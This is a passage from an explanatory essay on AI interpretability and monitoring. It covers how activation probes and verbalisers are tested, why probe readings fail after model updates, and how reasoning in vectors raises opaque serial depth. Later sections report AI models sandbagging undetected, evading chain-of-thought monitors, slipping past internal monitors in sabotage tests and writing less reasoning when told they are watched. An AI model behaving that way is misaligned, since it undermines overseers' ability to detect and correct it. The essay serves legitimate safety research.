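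In another test, the model learned from a system prompt that even numbers would be rewarded, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description led to more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't simply have promoted the words of the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might represent the task instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since either would respond to the edit in the same way. The effect was also fragile, and apparently couldn't be reproduced with the public version of the model.

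Another check is whether methods that wouldn't make the same mistakes agree. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to search its training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with untranslated replies. The descriptions could have been invented, but these examples are evidence that didn't come from the verbaliser. The Jacobian lens, which doesn't use a verbaliser, offers similar support for the hidden aim, since it produced "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in reward models.

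No dictionary exists for translating activations into words, so the best response is to test the translations. Quine's linguist has no dictionary either, but can still reject a translation that leads to false predictions. Overseers have reason to trust a translation of an activation when different kinds of methods support it and it predicts the results of new interventions better than rival translations do.

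Šekrst and Geld object that the check is least available where overseers most need it. For example, nobody can look up whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this belief in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the models never mentioned it. The rate was 4 per cent in ordinary coding sessions, and the rate in the evaluations generally fell when the prompts were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activations only registered artificial wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also pushed activations along a direction they had obtained by telling a model that it was being tested, and the descriptions then mentioned testing more often. This result makes artificial wording a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

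Overseers can sometimes test a description without knowing the model's beliefs. If a model really is approving a claim because of the director's rank, it should stop when the rank is removed from the prompt. The descriptions have so far done worst at predictions of this kind. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders and several other ways of reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

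## Whether a reading made on one model holds for the next

A reading that an overseer has tested thoroughly may no longer hold after the developer trains the model again. For example, a researcher's probe that reliably detects expense claims with wrong totals may become unreliable if the developer trains the model further, switches to a larger one, or starts giving the model invoices as well as claims.

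The reading could now fail in three ways. The network might store the same information in a different direction, so that the probe measures the wrong one. It might keep the direction but activate it in other circumstances or use it for something else. Or the label might have been right only for the claims the researcher checked it on, in which case it would fail on invoices even if the network had not changed.

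### When the direction moves

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The training data was XSTest, 450 prompts that contrast harmless questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones in similar words.

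The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC on XSTest, initially between 0.88 and 0.93, changed by −0.011 to +0.027. A probe measures only how far an activation lies along one direction. If the two classes form equal round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, slightly more than this formula predicts.

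Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses. He tested frozen probes on two chat models after 12 kinds of update and counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUC as a large drop. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused a large drop in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43 per cent, and LoRA on a quantised model in 54 per cent. The risk also depended on what the probe detected:

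| Probe's target | Large drops across all updates |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 7.9% |

Tsatsos also used XSTest, so he may have tested the kind of probe that holds up best. He chose the best layer for each model, while Duan read six fixed layers. But even a little fine-tuning can make probes perform worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes on one model lost 8.1 points after it was fine-tuned on 256 examples of refusals.

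In most of these cases the information was still present but encoded differently. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes whose performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a repair that needs no labels. A researcher runs the same prompts through the earlier and later checkpoints and fits an affine map, a linear map plus a constant, between the two sets of activations. This restored the probes in all nine cases, while a rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. Duan's label-free realignment repaired all 111 stale probes that needed it.

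Another approach is to describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of fixed reference examples. If all the activations rotate together, these similarities stay the same. After the refusal training, the best probes using these similarities lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

A probe can also fail without any rotation. Suppose claims with wrong totals score about +2, other claims score about −2, and the probe flags anything above zero. If further training lowers every score by 3, the averages become −1 and −5. The AUC stays the same because the wrong totals still score higher, but the probe no longer flags them. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), where researchers fine-tuned a model against a frozen probe and the harmful responses moved across its boundary until it flagged none of them. A new probe could still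 have separated the two classes.

A probe made for one model usually can't be applied to a larger one, because the larger model's activations contain more numbers than the probe has weights. A probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, has 3,584 weights, while an activation in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 numbers. Sharing a base model also seems to matter. Tsatsos cites a 2024 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which directions that detected hidden misbehaviour carried over between models built from the same base model, but not between models with different bases.

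### When the direction stays but its role changes

The role of a direction in a model's activations depends on what activates it and on what the network does in response. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the response differed between Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from it. They studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran the same reasoning text through both models. For each model, they computed a direction by averaging the activations shortly before the text backtracked and subtracting the overall average.

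The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as effectively as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack, so an overseer who had tested the direction only on the base model would have missed its effect on the reasoning model. Ward and colleagues examined only one pair of models. The direction was also often active when no backtracking followed, so it is at most one part of the mechanism.

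In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied what activates a feature by training sparse autoencoders on six base models and using them on the corresponding chat models. Reconstruction was only 7 to 8 per cent worse on the chat models, but at positions where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either model were active in both. Similar reconstruction may therefore not mean that the features have kept their meanings.

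They then looked at refusals in one model, Gemma-2-2B. They selected the 64 features that harmful instructions activated most relative to harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only five were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 to about 10 per cent, while removing one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70 per cent. An overseer who chose features to watch before chat training would have missed most of the important ones. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model, which has no template, at a line break.

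High similarity between two models' raw activations is also only weak evidence that a reading will carry over. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four tasks, and its activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals. But when he ran both sets through the same autoencoder, the similarity between the resulting lists of features was as low as 0.56. Tsatsos points out that a few very large coordinates dominate raw cosines, which can hide changes in the others. The autoencoder could also exaggerate a change, because each feature switches off below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a feature that falls from 1.05 to 0.95 disappears from the list.

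Reinforcement learning has changed activations less in the small models that researchers have been able to track. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on activations from a base model and its reinforcement learning checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction across checkpoints. Activations changed gradually, and most in late layers. Features for arithmetic operators and breaks between steps became more active, while some features for the objects and units in a problem became less active. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the training was short, so these results are weak evidence about the much longer runs at frontier laboratories.

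### When old features look new

Separate autoencoders can learn different features even from one model, so comparing two autoencoders is a poor way to compare two checkpoints. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both. It reads the activations of, say, a base model and a chat model on the same text and produces a single list of feature strengths f. It then rebuilds each model's activation using separate directions:

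ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its direction for the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compared the lengths of each feature's directions for the two models, and took features whose base-model direction had almost zero length to be products of chat training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features weren't new. The original crosscoder's sparsity penalty grows with the lengths of the directions. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, the crosscoder can lower its penalty by deleting the base direction, which makes the reconstruction only slightly worse. It can also rebuild the same concept from different features in the two models. For example, it might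 use a single feature for "taxi claim without a receipt" in the chat model but separate features for "taxi" and "missing receipt" in the base model, so the combined feature would look new.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new feature best fits the base model's activations, and divided this by the amount that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B failed this kind of test. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem.

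They also tested whether the improved crosscoder's features affected behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the early part of a response, the half of the features that looked most specific to chat closed 50 per cent of the gap from the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. But even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that now activates in different circumstances, the kind of change Galichin and colleagues describe.

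### When the label was right only for the test

Tsatsos's probes also show that a reading can be wrong even when the model has not changed. He tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the base models, at their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts and 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones. The label "harmful" was therefore partly wrong, because the probes also responded to prompts that only sounded harmful.

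A simple classifier that saw only the characters in each prompt provides a baseline for the probes. On XSTest its AUC was 0.73, well below the probes' 0.88 to 0.93. On OR-Bench it scored 0.64 and the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, so the weakest probe was barely better than the classifier. Thresholds carried over even less well. Those that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

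Probes for deception have similar weaknesses. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples fail after trivial changes in style, and that adding four styles to the training data helps them generalise to other styles. The probes also detected whether the model had instructions to deceive, not whether it succeeded. An overseer might want to know either, but couldn't tell which one a probe was detecting from a test in which the two always occurred together.

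Some probes carry over to new inputs. Goodfire's study of performative reasoning trained probes on MMLU to predict DeepSeek R1's final answers, then used them on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. They were right 67.8 per cent of the time. Further training on 19 GPQA questions made almost no difference, though training on more might have helped. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for falsehood caught more sabotage by AI agents than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, at the same rate of false alarms. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to about 153,000 examples. But every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family, so a result at one size may not hold at another.

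### Whether different models converge

Readings from one model would be easier to apply to others if all capable models represented things in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable models converge in this way, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Landau and Keren explain it as the claim that models become more alike as they improve because they are all approximating the same underlying reality. Huh and colleagues' evidence was that larger and better models organised the same inputs more similarly, even when one model processed text and the other images.

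The main measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, compares which inputs each model places close together. For each input x, let N_A(x) and N_B(x) be the k other inputs with the most similar activations in models A and B. Then

overlap = average of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

If k is 10 and the two models agree on four of a claim's ten nearest neighbours, that claim contributes 0.4.

Work in 2026 has narrowed the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between performance and similarity holds only for this measure. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected several measures for the similarity that would arise by chance. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the trend in neighbours survived the correction, but the trend in several measures of geometry largely disappeared. Gröger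 and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close together, not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise found, across 204 pairs of models, that alignment was weaker when the measure required closer agreement in the similarity values.

Even the trend in neighbours depends on how many inputs researchers compare. Huh and colleagues compared 1,024 inputs, and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend weakened in larger collections. This is probably because an input's nearest neighbours in a small collection may be only loosely related to it, so two models can agree on them without agreeing on finer distinctions.

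Even when two models agree on which inputs are neighbours, transferring a probe between them also requires the right direction and threshold. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to translate between models' vector spaces, including ways that don't use paired examples (vectors from both models for the same input). A method without pairs has to match the overall shape of one collection of vectors to that of another, so its success would be evidence that the models share structure. An overseer comparing successive checkpoints of one model doesn't need such a method, because running the same prompts through both gives as many pairs as needed.

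Even a perfect match would not settle what the vectors represent. Landau and Keren object that similarity measures compare only patterns of activation, which does not solve the disjunction problem. A probe for truth could transfer perfectly between two models with identical geometry, yet its direction might mean "widely believed" in both, so convergence can make a reading more stable without making it correct. The backtracking experiment gives another reason for caution, because the same direction can have different effects in two models.

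### Checking a reading after further training

Duan recommends that developers revalidate their probes by default after any fine-tuning. He also found that properties of a probe and its model, measured before fine-tuning, help predict which probes will fail, so developers can check the most fragile ones first.

An overseer could first run a fixed set of labelled cases through the new checkpoint and count how many the old probe catches at the threshold in use. If the old probe fails, the overseer could train a new one on the new checkpoint's activations to help explain why. If the new probe works, the information has probably moved, and realignment may be enough. If it fails too, the network may no longer store the information at that layer in a form that a linear probe can read. Realignment doesn't need labels, which makes it attractive for properties such as whether a model believes it is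 being tested, but it carries over any mistake in the original reading.

A probe can still work when its label no longer fits, so the overseer should also repeat the interventions that first supported the label and check whether the direction still has the same effect on the model's decisions. The labelled cases also need to change when the model's work changes. If the model starts to process invoices, for example, the overseer needs invoices with wrong totals and correct ones that look suspicious.

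Without such checks, a failed transfer can look like an improvement. If the direction has moved, alerts may become less frequent, as they would if the model had started to behave better. Regularly inserting known cases of misconduct would show which had happened. If the direction's role has changed, alerts may continue at the usual rate but no longer predict the same behaviour. A label that fits only the original test inputs may produce many false alarms on one kind of harmless document, or miss a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to include in the tests.

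## Reasoning that is never written down

If a probe fails after an update, the overseer can still read the model's reasoning text. Some architectures would replace part of that text with vectors passed from one step of reasoning to the next. The overseer would then have to rely on the activations for those steps.

Developers have good reasons to try having models reason in vectors instead of text. A sampled token can carry only about 17 bits back to the network's early layers. If an expense claim might have either a wrong total or a missing receipt, a model reasoning in text has to write about one first, whereas a vector could represent both possibilities at once. But a vector might not have any meaning that people share.

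### What the vectors inherit from human language

Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces some of the written reasoning with "continuous thoughts". As Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, the model feeds the final vector from a forward pass back in as the next input instead of sampling a token.

Human convention determines very little of what this vector means. In a pretrained model, a single multiplication turns the final vector into scores for possible next words, so the vector starts out linked to human vocabulary. But the model has never received such a vector as input, so human text can't have taught it how to respond to one. It has to learn this through further training, which may adjust the vectors to suit the layers that receive them, whether or not they still correspond to words. The link to words can survive this training, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*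 cites studies of CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into vectors, in which researchers could read the intermediate steps with the logit lens, and altering the activations changed the model's behaviour as expected.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it produces a token. This gives the model more steps of computation without more weights. The states between loops are ordinary activations, and no existing convention fixes their meaning for a reader. After the last loop, the model still samples a token from human vocabulary, so it can write a normal chain of thought, with more unwritten computation behind each token.

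Text diffusion models are the most favourable case. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all repeatedly. It passes two things from each draft to the next. One is the draft, whose tokens have the uses they acquired from human text. The other is a vector for each position, which mixes the vectors of the tokens the model is considering there. If it gives "total" a probability of 0.7 and "receipt" 0.3, the mixture is

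0.7 × vector("total") + 0.3 × vector("receipt")

This mixture is made of human words, but people have no convention for reading "70 per cent total, 30 per cent receipt" as a word. Sheffield and colleagues exclude mixtures of tokens from their interpretable steps for a similar reason.

A model can also write ordinary tokens while a second channel carries vectors from one forward pass to the next, as in the "full-bandwidth transformers" that Sheffield and colleagues discuss. Such a model could do most of its reasoning in the second channel.

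### Counting the steps between readable points

To compare such designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything a model computes, from the prompt to the answer, as one circuit of simple operations. They mark the points that people can interpret, which always include the input and the output. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next.

Strictly, it is the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, so a wasteful implementation doesn't count as deeper reasoning. The circuit must also be a reasonable size, because an enormous lookup table could give any answer in very few steps. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, so researchers calculate upper bounds.

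A rough estimate for a standard transformer is

depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is how many numbers an activation contains, and ⌈ ⌉ means "round up". The logarithms appear because the circuit adds numbers in pairs, which takes three rounds for eight numbers, 12 for 4,096 and 17 for 131,072. The formula allows for four sums across the activation in each layer, one sum across the text, and 17 other operations.

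With 60 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. The table applies the same estimate to other ways of running these layers.

| How the model uses its 60 layers | Layers run before the next readable token | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all of them once | 60 | 4,920 |
| Runs all of them twice | 120 | 9,840 |
| Runs 20 of them four times and the rest once | 120 | 9,840 |
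| Produces 100 continuous thoughts, then a token | 6,060 | 496,920 |

The last figure assumes that nobody can interpret the continuous thoughts. If an overseer could read them all, the depth would go back to 4,920.

Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps, or about 1 per cent, because a standard transformer passes information between positions in parallel. In a recurrent network, which passes a state from each position to the next, the longest opaque path grows in proportion to the length of the text.

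Estimates depend on which operations count as one step, so only figures from the same method are comparable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their own more detailed method to calculate bounds from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth, by their definition, has grown slowly in open models in recent years. They expect slow growth to continue if developers only scale up standard transformers, but they expect depth to increase greatly if developers adopt designs such as full-bandwidth transformers.

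### One model with two depths

"How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?" compares the model with the version of Gemma 4 from which it takes its architecture. An automatic tool gave Gemma 4 a bound of 21,235. For DiffusionGemma, the result depends on whether people can interpret what passes between drafts:

| Assumption about DiffusionGemma | Upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the states between drafts | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
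| People can read the states between drafts | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The higher figure allows for 48 rounds of revision. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third. But most of the difference between the two figures comes from a judgement about meaning, since the network and its weights are the same in both rows.

The researchers tested that judgement in two stages. They first checked whether the model needed anything in the mixtures beyond a few likely tokens. At every position and in every round, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and gave all others the same low score. Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3 per cent, preserved performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science.

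Even a few tokens could be a code, so the researchers checked which tokens they were. They generated responses to 800 real user prompts and compared the leading tokens in each round with the finished text. They counted a token as understood if it, or a token similar in meaning, appeared within ten positions of the same place in the final text. With the 3 per cent threshold, more than 85 per cent of tokens passed even in the earliest rounds. Many of the top eight tokens didn't pass, especially in later rounds, when the model was often nearly certain of one token and the other seven were probably noise. The researchers couldn't rule out that those seven carried hidden reasoning.

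This is good evidence that the intermediate states are mostly guesses at the final wording. However, the test was lenient. It counted a token as similar if it was among the 50 nearest tokens to any of up to 21 tokens in the final text, so a common word such as "the" could easily pass by accident. The test also compared the model's drafts with its own final text, so it can't show that the final text means what readers think.

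Even readable drafts can contain steps that the final text omits. In one experiment, DiffusionGemma had to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some successful attempts, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 had its usual meaning, but an overseer would have had to save the drafts to see it.

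In monitoring tests, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4, partly because it writes long responses in blocks of 256 tokens and bases each block on the finished text of the earlier ones, as an ordinary model would. The researchers warn that their result might not hold for a different design, or after a lot of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes. The way DiffusionGemma builds its mixtures keeps them close to the vectors of real tokens, but other models that reason in vectors might not be restricted in this way.

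Sheffield and colleagues' rule excludes mixtures of tokens, so it would seem to give DiffusionGemma the higher depth whatever the results of these tests. A developer can apply that rule before training, while the readability test needs a finished model and may need repeating after every update.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. In a *Fortune* article on safety experts' concerns about the design, Kahn (2026) writes that OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

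Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons other than changes in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues report that he also said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra might pass twice through a stack of layers as deep as GPT-4's, but it couldn't produce a long series of continuous thoughts between words. Outsiders can't check the claim without knowing how many layers each model has and how many times Astra repeats them.

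The critics accepted that Astra's own reasoning might still be readable. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more that OpenAI would make looping normal and that other companies would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called using recurrent depth "potentially reckless", noting that the agents' chains of thought had been essential for reconstructing the Hugging Face attack. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, warned that such techniques could make this kind of monitoring difficult or impossible.

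OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI still seems to be understating how much monitorability has been lost.

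Some of Astra's evasion involved no misleading text. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it that someone was monitoring its chain of thought. A few successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls.

None of this shows that looping made Astra harder to monitor. The system card's summary gives no cause for the decrease, and its section on training doesn't mention recurrence. Astra also differs from Sol in its pretraining data and reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare two models that differ only in looping.

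### How much Astra can do without writing

Greater depth should help most with tasks that need many steps, each depending on the last. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested this by making Astra answer without any reasoning text. Astra was always right when it had to follow a chain of up to ten lookups, such as finding a claimant's manager, then that manager's manager. GPT-5.5 had scored 63 per cent. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, Astra scored 55 per cent, up from GPT-5.5's 1 per cent. Only Astra was instructed to answer immediately, so part of the improvement could be due to the prompt.

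The researchers also estimated Astra's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that Astra completes on half its attempts. Their estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

These estimates are very uncertain. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to find its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced their main estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. Among the 16 benchmarks for which a separate horizon could be estimated, the median was only two to three minutes, but that leaves out the tasks Astra mastered.

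Looping should produce gains on dependent steps like Astra's, but better pretraining could also explain them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

### OpenAI's study of the causes

In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues published a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. As proxies for monitorability, they measured what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one.

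Base models with lower perplexity tend to reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average penalty per token, in bits, so a model with an average penalty of 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. The correlation makes sense because many human documents state a result without showing the working. To predict the "65" in "the total is 65", a model may have to do the addition in its activations. Pretraining therefore teaches a model what people mean by "total" and also rewards it for working out totals without writing down the steps.

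Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Pachocki said in September that the growing difficulty of monitoring would not depend on architecture. These improvements qualify his statement but don't contradict it, because monitoring could become harder even if architectures stayed the same. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

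Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect. The proxies measure what a model could do, but a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and more control over wording doesn't always help a model evade a monitor. The researchers still expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

Companies that process millions of requests also have a financial incentive to choose a model that writes less, according to Inc. Russia. A smaller model that reasons for longer can get the same results and is easier to monitor, but it costs more.

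Later evidence is mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some cases. In December, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) described an extra training stage that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in three models after other training had made their reasoning less useful to monitors. In principle, a private code could also be informative about the output, so the reward alone doesn't favour the human meanings of words. The training also can't reveal reasoning that a model does entirely in vectors.

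### Whether overseers could still read the reasoning

If a model can carry out long reasoning in vectors instead of text, an overseer might understand every word it writes and still miss the steps that determined what it did, because those steps would leave no trace in the text.

The damage could also extend to models that do reason in words. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model with low opaque depth might inherit abilities, including the ability to hide messages in its reasoning, by training on the output of a model with high opaque depth. They ask developers to disclose such training.

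One reply is that every transformer already does some of its reasoning unseen. Even the standard model in the table performs thousands of sequential operations before each token, and overseers have still found its reasoning text useful. Running the layers twice allows more of this hidden work, but the amount is still limited.

People disagree about how much that limit protects overseers. In the comments on the estimate of Astra's time horizon, one reader argues that even four minutes would be enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. Another answers that an hour isn't enough for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors. The estimate can't settle this, because it comes mostly from short problems with definite answers. It also measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model spends planning.

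A standard or looped transformer could follow a short unwritten plan from one token to the next by working it out again at each token. But any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through its tokens, so a long plan must leave something in the text. A model that reasons in continuous thoughts doesn't have this limit, because each thought can build on the complete result of the last.

The other reply is that overseers can translate the vectors, but the encouraging results for DiffusionGemma and CODI both come from models whose vectors stayed closely connected to words. If training rewarded only correct answers, the vectors might stop corresponding to anything people have words for. A translator would then have to compress thousands of numbers into a sentence and could leave out the part that mattered. The same methods already produce many false details when translating ordinary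 activations. An overseer of a long chain of continuous thoughts would need a reliable translation of every step.

A developer could remove everything from the vectors except what a few tokens can express, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with DiffusionGemma, and see whether the model still works as well. This may be better than translating a vector and hoping that the translation is complete. If the model does work as well, the developer could keep the restriction in place when the model is in use. The overseer would then have all the information that passes between steps in words, and could edit those words to test whether the model uses them as people do. If performance falls sharply, the model may be relying on information that those few words don't express, and the developer would know this before release.
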